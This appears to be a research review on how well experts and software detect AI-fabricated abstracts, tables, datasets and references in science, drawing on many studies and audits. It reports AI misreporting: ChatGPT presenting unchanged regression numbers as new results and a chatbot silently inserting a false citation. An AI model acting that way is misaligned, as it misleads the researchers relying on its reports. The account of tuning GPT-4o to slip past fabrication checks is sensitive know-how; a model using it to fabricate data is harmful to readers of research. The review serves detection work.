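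Abani and colleagues conclude that subject knowledge helps. Several neurologists agreed, and one reported struggling with the coronavirus abstracts because the topic was unfamiliar. But the numbers support this only weakly. The advantage for the familiar subject was three people at the first stage and one at the second, which could easily be chance. The study also used only one pair of texts for each level of familiarity, so ChatGPT may have written a less convincing abstract about meningitis. Some of the neurologists might have seen the published meningitis paper before. The neurologists were also co-authors of the study, although they did not know which text was which.

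Other comparisons don't show much benefit from experience either. Hack and colleagues cite research on orthopaedic texts in which neither seniority nor specialty predicted how well reviewers could identify AI writing. In *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, eight spine specialists, who all reviewed for journals and had more than ten years of experience, flagged 62 of 128 AI abstracts and 49 of 112 human ones as AI-written. Their *d′* was about 0.1, barely better than guessing. However, all these researchers asked whether AI wrote the text, and a surgeon's training might help more with judging whether the results could be true.

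Seeing more of the paper had a larger effect in the veterinary study. After the neurologists read the introductions and references, correct judgements rose from 15 of 39 to 28 of 39, or 72%. But on the meningitis paper, five people corrected a wrong answer and the number of correct answers rose by only three, so two others must have changed a right one.

The invented references seem to have been unusually easy to suspect. ChatGPT at first declined to supply any, so Abani and colleagues asked it for "15 fictitious references". One neurologist picked the AI version of the cannabinoid paper only because the cited authors had generic names such as Davis, Johnson and Smith. Topaz and colleagues found that newer models often start an author list with the right person and invent the co-authors, so a specialist would have less to notice. Abani and colleagues also deleted references that named anyone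 involved in the study. In a small field, this probably removed some of the names the neurologists would have recognised most easily in the genuine lists.

### Tests with newer models

Hack and colleagues tested whether urologists could tell abstracts written by AI models from 2026 from those written by humans. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash the main text of 15 published urology papers, without titles or authors. Each model wrote an abstract for every paper, with instructions to use only the findings in the text and invent nothing. Eight urologists, seven of them still in specialist training, then read these 45 abstracts and the 15 originals and judged whether a human or AI had written each one.

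The urologists correctly identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones, so they called 37.6% of the human abstracts AI-generated. These rates give an overall *d′* of about 0.3. The results varied by model. The urologists judged Claude's abstracts to be human-written 60.0% of the time, almost as often as they did the human ones.

| Study | Model | Were the AI text's results invented? | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | *d′* |
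|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | ChatGPT, December 2022 | Yes | 68% | 14% | 1.55 |
| Öztürk and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2024 | Yes | 21% | None shown | Unknown |
| Hack and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | No | 57% | 38% | 0.5 |
| Hack and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | No | 51% | 38% | 0.3 |
| Hack and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 40% | 38% | 0.1 |

The exact figures for each model are unstable. Leaving out one of the eight urologists changed whether the results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini differed significantly from those for human abstracts, and only Claude's result stayed the same in this respect. A very similar study of ear, nose and throat abstracts, also led by Hack, gives the urology findings some support. Its twenty clinicians were right 44.7% of the time overall, and Claude was again among the models they most often mistook for a human. Grok was by far the easiest to recognise.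 Unlike the urologists, these clinicians misjudged human abstracts more often than AI ones.

Hack and colleagues gave the models real findings to report, so the urologists, unlike Gao's and Shcherbiak's reviewers, had no invented content to notice. The fall in *d′* since 2022 therefore does not mean that experts have become worse at detecting invented studies. The urology experiment suggests that style now helps readers very little, but it did not test how well urologists would do if the same models had to make up the patients, measurements and complications. Having to invent these would give the models more chances to make mistakes that a specialist would notice.

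In *Performance of artificial intelligence-generated vs human-authored abstracts in a real-world setting*, Kresoja, Schöber and colleagues (2025) report a test at a cardiology congress that compared AI-generated abstracts with ones by human researchers. The reviewers did not know which were which, and their ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly, according to Hack and colleagues. According to *Semantic Similarity, Phrase Analysis, and Expert Evaluation of Human versus LLM-Generated Abstracts*, the AI abstracts described imaginary data. If so, the result contrasts with the one from Vienna, where reviewers rated invented research nearly three points lower for quality. A better model or what the reviewers had already heard about AI could explain the difference. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the reviewers found the abstracts equally good, since a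 small test can miss a real gap.

Even a perfect tie in the ratings would not show that the cardiologists believed the data. The urologists in Hack's study also rated the abstracts by all three models about as credible as the human ones, with averages between 3.28 and 3.42 out of 5. They were right to, because the findings were real.

### The cues reviewers use

Reviewers in different studies give similar reasons for suspecting AI. The three who recognised Öztürk and colleagues' manuscript as AI-generated mentioned template-like phrasing, repetition, a superficial discussion and unusual formatting of the statistics. Some of the veterinary neurologists called ChatGPT's writing verbose and superficial. The urologists looked for generic wording and a lack of concrete clinical detail, and Gao's reviewers had looked for vagueness in 2022.

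Vagueness may have been a useful clue with the first version of ChatGPT, but there is little sign that it works now. GPT-5.5's urology abstracts contained 66 numbers on average, compared with 30 in the human abstracts and about 35 in those by Claude and Gemini. Yet the urologists recognized GPT-5.5's abstracts as AI-written more often than the other models'. Hack and colleagues suggest that so many numbers made the abstracts seem mechanical. The urologists may therefore not have relied on the reasons they gave.

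The same feature can also lead different readers to opposite conclusions. One veterinary neurologist said an AI-generated manuscript had better English than the human-written one. Another thought a human-written abstract sounded slightly robotic, but added that the wording might just be concise. Scientists often write formulaically, especially in abstracts, and many write in a second language. A reviewer who treats stiff or clumsy prose as a sign of AI will therefore mistake some real research for AI-generated work.

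The urologists' confidence did not predict whether they were right. They got 61.0% of their judgements right when they felt most confident, 49.8% at the next level down, and 66.7% at the lowest level, though that level included only nine judgements. They also agreed with each other no more than expected by chance. If they had all noticed the same real clues, they would have tended to suspect the same abstracts, as the reviewers in Vienna did to a modest degree. An editor therefore couldn't have made these judgements reliable by trusting the most confident ones or taking a vote.

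Content errors are more promising clues, because a specialist can catch them however well the text is written. One neurologist picked out the claim, near the start of ChatGPT's meningitis abstract, that the disease can cause severe neurological deficits. The neurologist explained that the claim is true, but such deficits are rare and a specialist would not open with them.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Generate Fraudulent but Authentic-Looking Scientific Medical Articles*, researchers had ChatGPT invent a complete medical article in a matter of hours. The article contained minor inaccuracies and small flaws in the study design, but these showed no particular pattern, and the researchers could not distinguish them from human errors. A reviewer who finds such a flaw has a reason to ask for corrections but little reason to conclude that the study never took place.

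A careful invention might contain no such errors. *LLM-REVal* (2025), a study of AI reviewers, notes that fabricated findings are very hard to identify during review unless the paper contradicts itself or gets a fact wrong. Öztürk and colleagues' cardiac arrest study illustrates the difficulty. Emergency doctors know roughly how many patients survive and which factors matter, and a model trained on the same literature can produce figures to match. Reviewers can judge whether those figures agree with earlier studies, but they would need to see the patient records to know whether anyone had collected them.

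## Can readers tell invented tables and datasets from real ones?

Readers may be slightly better than chance at telling an invented table from a real one, but the evidence comes from just three people, all PhD candidates in computer science. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) showed them 50 tables, 25 from real papers on language processing and 25 from papers that a language model had made up. The students saw each table on its own, in random order, and marked it "AI" or "Human". Their AUC was 0.66, so an invented table looked more suspicious to them than a real one about two times in three.

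With only 25 tables of each kind, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 0.51 to 0.81. It would be wider if it allowed for differences between readers, and three student volunteers from one field can't represent readers in general. Huang and colleagues call the quiz exploratory. They also asked who had made each table, not whether its results were real. Prose style offers fewer clues in a table than in an abstract, but the students could still have judged a table by its shape.

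Researchers have run larger tests with scientific images. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, more than 800 people judged whether pictures of tissue samples were real or AI-generated. The experts did better than the novices but still weren't reliable. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) cites a blind survey in which 250 scientists were right about microscope images only 40–51% of the time. Tables differ from images because a reader can check whether the numbers agree with each other and with the sample size.

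### What gives an invented table away

Huang and colleagues also built a program to detect invented tables. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers about experiments that nobody had run, and they collected 1,012 recent human papers on similar topics. They then made two versions of every table. One keeps the title, headings and row labels but hides the numbers, and the other keeps only the digits. For each version, they calculated the perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. The mismatch for a table *T* is

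*f*(*T*) = slog[PPL(digits) − PPL(headings)]

where PPL is perplexity and slog(*z*) is log(1 + *z*) for positive *z* and −log(1 − *z*) for negative *z*, which stops extreme values from dominating. If the perplexity is 12 for the digits and 4 for the headings, for example, the mismatch is log 9, or about 2.2. A high value means that the numbers are unusual for a table with such ordinary headings.

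Huang and colleagues mainly argue that GPT-4o copies the headings and layout of real tables well but picks numbers that fit them less well. A model can learn the names of benchmarks and rival systems from other papers. Real results come from measurement and are messier than invented ones, with large gains on some tests and losses on others.

The mismatch was indeed higher on average in the invented papers, but it is a weak signal by itself. An appendix gives the AUC for each kind of information separately:

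| Information used | AUC on GPT-4o papers |
|---|---|
| Mismatch between digits and headings | 0.64–0.79 |
| Perplexity of the headings | 0.84–0.85 |
| Perplexity of the digits | 0.86–0.89 |
| Digit patterns and decimal places | 0.95 |
| Shape of the table | 0.96 |
| Everything combined | 0.987 |

The ranges come from calculating perplexity with three different models. Shape covers features such as the number of rows and columns and the share of cells that contain numbers. It separated invented papers from real ones very well without using the values, and even the headings separated them better than the mismatch did. So GPT-4o didn't copy real layouts very closely. Much of the detector's success may come from patterns produced by one model filling in one template, which other invented papers may not share.

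The detector did worse on papers by GPT-5.2, a newer model whose papers Huang and colleagues had kept out of the training data. The AUC fell from 0.987 on GPT-4o's papers to 0.883 on GPT-5.2's. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of human papers, the detector caught 93% of GPT-4o's papers and only 22% of GPT-5.2's. If one paper in 100 were invented, about 15% of the flags would be correct for GPT-4o and 4% for GPT-5.2. Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, a leading language-processing conference, and it flagged 17. False alarms could easily account for all of them, since 5% of 1,469 is 73.

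Some of the signs are visible without software, because GPT-4o's numbers were too tidy. In its tables, 42% of columns ran strictly upwards or downwards, compared with 19% in human tables, and the most common value made up 20% of the numbers, compared with 11% in human tables. The human tables had more decimal places. In half of their rows, one number was the difference between two others, as when a table gives an old score, a new score and the gain, compared with only 24% of GPT-4o's rows. These are averages with a lot of overlap, and many real tables have a sorted column, so tidiness is only a reason to look more closely. The pattern is hard to reconcile with the mismatch measure, because repeated and sorted numbers should be easier for a language model to predict.

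Invented measurements can be too tidy as well. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, compared AI-made readings from an electrical circuit with real ones. They checked both against Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. The real readings departed from the law by about 0.006 ohms because real instruments are noisy. The AI-made readings departed by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is no more than a computer's rounding error. Presumably the model's script had calculated one quantity from the others. Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot produce valid data for unfamiliar experiments, but a single circuit is weak evidence for such a general claim.

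### Checking an average by hand

*Tools of the data detective* (2025), a review of ways to detect anomalies in psychology, separates tools that need the raw data from those that need only summary statistics, such as averages. The simplest check on summary statistics is the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Brown and Heathers (2016) introduced in *The GRIM test*.

Suppose that 20 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, and a paper gives their average as 3.48. Every answer is a whole number, so the total must be a whole number too. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of answers can average 3.48. The general method takes a minute with a calculator:

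1. Multiply the average by the number of answers: 3.48 × 20 = 69.6.
2. Round to the nearest whole number: 70.
3. Divide by the number of answers, and round to as many decimal places as the paper gives: 70 / 20 = 3.50.
4. Compare the result with the printed average. If they differ, the average is impossible.

An average of *N* whole-number answers, reported to two decimal places, can have only about *N* of the 100 possible endings. An invented average therefore has about a 20% chance of passing if there are 20 answers and a 75% chance if there are 75. From 100 answers upwards, nearly every invented average passes. Testing several averages together is more revealing, since six invented averages, each from 75 people, would all pass only 18% of the time. The test also works on percentages, and is useful up to about 1,000 people when they are reported to one decimal place. Brown and Heathers give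 the example of 29.1% of 847 people, which is impossible because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

A genuine average can fail the GRIM test if the reader misunderstands how the researchers calculated it. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men respond to the smell of women's sexual arousal. A critic found averages that looked impossible, but the experimenters replied that each person's score was an average of two or three ratings, which made some of the reported averages possible. In the example above, three ratings from each of 20 people would make 60 answers, and a total of 209 would give the suspicious 3.48 after rounding. Ages recorded in decimals and dropouts that change the number of answers can also cause false failures.

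Even when the test correctly flags an impossible average, that is much better evidence of a mistake than of fabrication. Brown and Heathers tried the test on psychology articles published in leading journals between 2011 and 2015, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 71 articles they could test, 36 had at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets, all of which confirmed at least one reporting error. If half of the testable papers fail, a single failure is weak evidence that a study never took place.

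### Datasets of people who don't exist

A model can also invent raw data, including individual participants. Joranger, Lafontan and Brevik (2025), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability to Synthesize a Health Science Master's Thesis*, had ChatGPT make up interviews with seven students and a dataset with ten numerical variables, then write a paper from each. All three teach at a Norwegian university, and they judged the data credible and both papers good enough to pass.

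However, Joranger and colleagues were marking material they had produced themselves and knew to be invented. No independent examiner read it, so the study can't show how often an examiner would be fooled. They also used real data as a guide, which partly explains why the numbers looked realistic. They admit that several variables would still have unrealistic distributions if examined closely.

An examiner who reran the analysis would have noticed other problems. Nine of the 28 correlations were wrong. When Joranger and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a regression that calculated the standard errors differently, it presented the old numbers as new results. But examiners at their university don't usually rerun students' analyses. Examiners would have had even less to check in the interviews, which contained no arithmetic. The clearest warning in that paper was probably its reference list, where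 seven of the 11 references appeared to be invented.

Statisticians have examined a fake eye surgery trial from 2023 much more closely. A team led by the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare used GPT-4 to invent 300 patients with keratoconus, a disease of the cornea. In the invented data, one kind of corneal transplant worked better than another. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) notes that a real trial with 77 patients found that the two operations had similar results for up to two years.

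At *Nature*'s request, the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu examined the dataset. They found patients whose names didn't match their recorded sex and too many ages ending in 7 or 8. The patients' eye test results before surgery also didn't correlate with their results afterwards. Wilkinson nevertheless thought the data "at least superficially plausible".

Matthias Wjst obtained the dataset from the Italian team and was less impressed. *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* reports seven flaws that Wjst found with a quick script. No values were missing, which is nearly impossible in a real trial. Some operations took place at weekends, although the surgery was planned, and a suspicious number of patients were 17 years old. Examiners also have to know the disease to judge whether a missing correlation is suspicious. Wjst disagreed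 with Wilkinson and Lu about the eye tests because Wjst did not expect a strong correlation between vision before and after the operation.

Wjst, Wilkinson and Lu all knew the dataset was fake before they started. They could keep looking until they found something, and they might have found a few oddities in a real dataset too. Wjst remarks that a genuine dataset would have been very helpful for comparison.

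Wjst then joined several of the original team for a larger study, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three imaginary eye studies, then ran 304 tests and found 103 signs of fabrication, about one for every three tests. Among the most common were mismatched names, first visits at weekends and variables with almost no correlation between them. The model also miscalculated ages, and some measurements had repetitive last digits.

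### What patient records reveal

A reviewer can look for flaws like these only if the authors share the data. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) gives the best evidence of how much difference this makes. Carlisle, an editor at the journal, looked for false data in all 526 randomised trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. He found it in 6 of the 373 trials (2%) for which he had no patient records, and in 67 of the 153 (44%) for which he had a spreadsheet of every patient's measurements.

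That gap overstates how much the records helped, because at first Carlisle asked for them only when a trial already looked suspicious. In early 2019 the journal began to request them from all authors in seven countries that submitted many trials. In a fairer comparison, of all trials submitted before and after this change, the share in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% (12 of 314) to 29% (61 of 212). Carlisle's growing experience or suspicion could explain some of the rise, but probably not most of it.

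Carlisle did much of this work in Excel. He coloured the cells by value to make repeats stand out, sorted the columns, counted how often each last digit appeared and recalculated the averages in the manuscript. He found copied blocks of data, impossible values and wrong calculations. Occasionally he could spot a problem from the manuscript alone. One trial reported 32 rates, such as 26 out of 100 patients, and the first number was even every time. If odd and even numbers are equally likely, the chance of this is about one in four billion.

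In Carlisle's study, "false data" includes honest mistakes as well as fabrication. In 40 of the 153 trials with patient records (26%), he thought the problems were bad enough that the trial would have been retracted had it been published. These were his own judgements, as he points out, so some may be false alarms. He also missed problems at first. He noticed repeated sequences in one spreadsheet only at the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data. The journal had already published another trial when he sorted its 536 rows by age, height and weight and saw that segments had been copied.

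Journals can usually get patient data if they ask before publication. Bramley's *Ask, and it shall be given you* (2024) reports that *Anaesthesia* received the data it requested for 59 of 68 trials (87%). For six of the trials, the request alone led the researchers to find their own errors. Readers have less leverage after publication. In *Balloon catheter plus concurrent vaginal misoprostol versus vaginal misoprostol alone*, a review of ways to induce labour, the reviewers obtained records for only eight of 22 trials and excluded three of those eight over problems such as duplicated rows. Readers can't rely on how a paper looks instead. In Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall's *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (2024), the seriously flawed trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but the researchers couldn't otherwise reliably tell them from the rest.

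### Which checks better models may defeat

Carlisle's trials all date from before ChatGPT, and much of the false data he found was copied. People who invent data by hand often copy and paste to save work, but a language model can generate a thousand different patients as easily as ten. Carlisle's 44% therefore can't be taken as a detection rate for AI-made datasets.

Taloni and colleagues gave a customised version of GPT-4o detailed instructions for avoiding the flaws they had found, and it made 12 more datasets. The signs of fabrication fell from 103 to 14 in 304 tests, and four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic. The remaining 14 signs are weak evidence, because genuine data would produce about 15 if each test had a false-alarm rate of 5%. However, the instructions targeted these particular tests, so an examiner using different ones might have caught more.

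The checks most likely to stop working are those that look for simple slips, such as mismatched names, weekend surgery, wrong ages and a lack of missing values. A person or model that knows about these slips can easily avoid them. The GRIM test still works against averages that a model writes straight into a table, but averages calculated correctly from an invented dataset will always pass. The test would also have been of little use against GPT-4o's cardiac arrest manuscript, because it had nearly 1,000 invented patients. Detectors trained on one model's tables can become much less useful on tables from the next model, as Huang and colleagues' detector did.

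Relationships between variables are probably harder to fake. The median spreadsheet in Carlisle's study had 49 columns, or 1,176 pairs, any of which might look wrong to an expert. Some of Taloni and colleagues' improved datasets still had variables with suspicious distributions. But this difficulty may not last either. Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, found that GPT-4o's invented surgical patients closely resembled those in a real database when the model had statistics to work from. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) warns that invented patient data can be plausible enough to avoid triggering automated alarms.

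Evidence from outside the dataset doesn't depend on how well a model can fabricate data. Wjst notes that the fake eye trial had no entry in any study registry and no backup data to show an investigator. A registry entry is only weak evidence that a trial took place, because a dishonest author can register a fake one. Rerunning a paper's code will only reproduce its results from the same invented patients. Hospital records of operations on 300 invented patients would be much harder to supply.

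## How many invented references get past authors, reviewers and editors, and why?

Anyone with an internet connection can look up a reference, whereas few readers can obtain hospital records. Yet researchers probably posted or published well over 100,000 invented references in 2025. Most seem to have gone unnoticed because nobody looked them up, so the totals are little guide to how well a careful checker would do.

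### Counting references that match nothing

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count of invented references so far, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Three of its four collections contain preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth is a random 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research.

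The team checked whether each cited title exists, in four steps:

1. They searched for the title in an index built from two large databases of academic work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. They used a language model to remove items that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They repaired badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54%.
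4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar, and accepted a title if it had a clear match or if several papers cited it.

Some real works fail all four steps, for example because no major database lists them. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure how much the share of unmatched references has risen since before language models were widely used, and never label an individual reference as invented. If 1.0% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025, for example, they would count 0.4% of the 2025 references as invented.

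By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. That is about 12,700 invented references a month, nearly two-thirds of them in PubMed Central. The steepest growth began in mid-2024. Assuming the trends continued to December, the total for 2025 was 146,932.

This estimate assumes that the share of unmatched references would have stayed flat without language models. The share was fairly stable until late 2022, which supports the assumption. Other changes could have raised it afterwards, such as more activity by paper mills or more citations of works too new for the databases. But language models are probably the main cause of the increase, because papers whose wording suggests heavier AI use also had more unmatched references, as did the arXiv subfields where AI writing was more common (a correlation of 0.44).

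The baseline is necessary because references to non-existent works are older than ChatGPT. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) traces one that appears in papers apparently published in 2019 and 2021. Google Scholar had created an entry for the missing work because other papers cited it.

Zhao and colleagues call their total conservative, and two features of their method support this. They checked only titles, so a composite reference with a real title and invented authors counts as real. The fourth step also accepts any title that several papers cite, even if the reference is invented.

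### Why other counts differ

*Fabricated citations*, an audit by Topaz's group published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains the method. The group's software used each reference's identifier to retrieve a record and compared that record with the reference. If they didn't match, it searched four databases for the cited title, and counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it.

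Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) graphs the number of invented references per 10,000 papers. This rate rose more than twelvefold, from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025, and reached 56.9 in early 2026. News reports often give the increase as "from 4 to 57 per 10,000" without clear units, but these figures are neither a share of papers nor a share of references. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 to one in 277.

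These numbers are far below those of Zhao and colleagues, who estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's group found in three years of papers. The main reason is probably that Topaz's group checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), this excluded 23% of the 125.6 million references. A non-existent article has no PubMed identifier, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another article's number.

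A commenter on Retraction Watch's report suggests that publishers' matching software attaches many of these wrong numbers, and that most of the blatant inventions are in the excluded 23%. The commenter also describes a 2025 materials science paper, outside the audit's scope, with at least nine apparently invented references. One lists "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as its authors.

Topaz's group estimated that 91% of the references their software flagged really had no source. As Practical Neurology notes, they did not estimate what share of all invented references it caught. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out many details of the method, which the group had validated on 500 records. The rise over time is therefore better established than the total number of invented references.

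*Nature* journalists Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, to screen more than 4,000 publications that five large publishers released in 2025. The software ranked the publications by risk, and the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 contained at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist. The suspicious references in another 22 were genuine, and the remaining 13 publications were unclear.

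If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference. The 65 are a minimum for the sample, because the software also found some risk in several hundred lower-ranked publications that nobody checked by hand. Extending the rate to all publishers is much less certain, because smaller publishers have fewer resources for checking and may have a higher rate.

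| Count | References or publications examined | What counted as invented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in four collections | Rise in unmatched titles above the earlier level | 0.21%–1.91% of references in August 2025 |
| Topaz's group | 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier | Title in none of four databases | 1 in 458 papers in 2025, 1 in 277 in early 2026 |
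| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 publications from five publishers | No trace in a search by hand | At least 1 in 62 publications in 2025 |

Papers written with the newest models may contain fewer invented references. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the prompts that Walters and Wilder used in 2023, when 55% of the references GPT-3.5 gave were fabricated. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated any, although some other recent models still did. But those prompts let a model choose well-known works, which is easier than finding a reference that supports a particular sentence. Improvements also take time to reach journals, since biomedical papers typically appear 100 to 200 days after submission.

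### A few in each paper, often under famous names

In Topaz's audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers (91%) had only one or two invented references. The worst example the group describes is a 2025 surgical paper in which 18 of the 30 references they could check were invented.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern. On arXiv, the share of papers with some, but no more than 10%, of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Heavily affected papers were more common on SSRN, where their share rose by 2.0 points, but the share of lightly affected papers rose by 7.4 points. This pattern fits a large number of authors who accept a model's suggestions, most of which are real, without checking them all, and a few fraudulent authors could not produce it.

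Authors whose papers contain invented references tend to be less experienced. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers, often the senior members of their teams, had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, they had published 27% fewer. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented references. Newer researchers know less of the literature, so they have more trouble recognising that a cited work doesn't exist. But they may also use AI more, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

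Zhao and colleagues tried to match the authors credited in arXiv reference lists to real researchers. Names in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match anyone, but those that did match belonged to researchers with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those credited in comparable real references. Prominent names appear more often in a model's training text, which probably explains the difference. The real references in the same papers also tended to credit prominent authors, so relying on AI suggestions may shift credit towards well-known researchers even when every cited work exists.

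Researchers credited with work they didn't write are better placed than most to notice, because they know what they have written. But they have to come across the citation first, as Cabanac did through an automatic alert. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, to tell her that a retracted article had falsely cited her and five other scholars. Richardson was surprised to hear from the editor and suspects that most such citations are never discovered.

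### What moderators and journals remove

arXiv's moderators look over submissions before posting them, with help from automated screening. Zhao and colleagues analysed 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The team estimates that 78.8% of invented references nevertheless passed moderation and appeared on the site.

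arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they did not necessarily spot the other 21.2% of invented references. Poor manuscripts tend to have more invented references, so rejecting them for other faults removes some of those references too. If invented references were 4.5 times as common in rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones throughout, the rejected manuscripts contained only about 6% of all submitted references but 21% of the invented ones.

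Journals do not seem to remove many of the rest. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, checked their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure can't be multiplied by the 78.8% to get an overall survival rate, because the two come from different preprint servers.

The 85.3% also covers only papers that a journal eventually published. If an editor rejected a manuscript over its references and no other journal accepted it, the sample would not include it. Some of the unmatched references may also be real but obscure works, which an editor would have no reason to delete. The figure therefore measures how rarely published papers lose their invented references between preprint and publication, and it probably understates how many invented references journals stop.

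Evidence from submissions supports the same conclusion. Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, told Naddaf and Quill that his company's software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submitted manuscripts as in published papers. He sells the software, and the gap does not directly measure detection because journals also reject many of those manuscripts for other reasons. More direct evidence comes from Alison Johnston, co-editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, who rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She flags unusual references with plagiarism software and checks them by hand, which she did not do before 2025.

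A journal's standing gives only limited protection against invented references. Zhao and colleagues divided biomedical journals into ten groups by impact and found clearly fewer in the top group and clearly more in the bottom one. In the middle groups, the rate varied between 0.11% and 0.24% with no consistent trend.

When Topaz's group checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers it had found, neither correcting nor retracting them. Many of those papers were only months old, and publishers may not have known about the problem, so the figure doesn't show that they refused to act.

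People also disagree about what publishers should do. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, argue in a commentary on the audit that publishers should retract a paper with an invented reference, partly because this would make other authors more careful. Resnik told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how much the reference supports the results. Topaz prefers correction when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings. Correction seems more proportionate for a stray background citation, but an editor still has to find out whether the authors read the rest of their sources.

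An invented reference that stays in print can spread. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that other papers cite but that the team could not trace to any real publication. An author who searches for one of these titles will find the entry and may take it as confirmation that the work exists. Tay warns that review articles can spread the error further by repeating claims from a paper whose evidence was fabricated. Topaz's audit found 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review papers and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, so the higher rate does not show that a given reference in a review is more likely to be invented.

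### How careful authors miss them

Topaz began the audit after an invented reference turned up in his own work. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He studies AI and knew that chatbots invent references, so he checked his citations, but he missed a false one that the chatbot had inserted. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the false citation also got through several layers of peer review before an editor questioned it.

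Topaz had not asked the tool to find sources. Authors normally check a reference when they add it, and may not expect the tool to change the reference list when they ask it for better wording. Checking the references protects the final manuscript only if authors do it after the last AI edit.

In July 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) retracted a commentary for a similar reason. The article, published in September 2025 by two researchers in Israel, was about immune tissue in the membranes around the ageing brain. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, report that the researchers used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and did not check the result before submitting the article. Most of the article's dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The researchers had also used AI to make the article's figure, which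 broke the journal's rules.

If that account is right, the authors started with identifiers for real articles and lost them in a clerical step, unlike a student who asks a chatbot for sources and never reads any. The case also shows how far a reference list can get at a prestigious journal without being checked. If more than half of the references were invented, anyone who looked up three at random would have had a better than seven-in-eight chance of finding at least one invention.

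The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by an American high school student who had used AI to find and understand sources. The journal found evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review, so we can't infer from the paper's acceptance that honest reviewers would have missed the invented references. A demography journal retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong whose first author was a doctoral student. The corresponding author, a professor, evidently hadn't caught the invented references either, and gave up an associate deanship at the University of Hong Kong.

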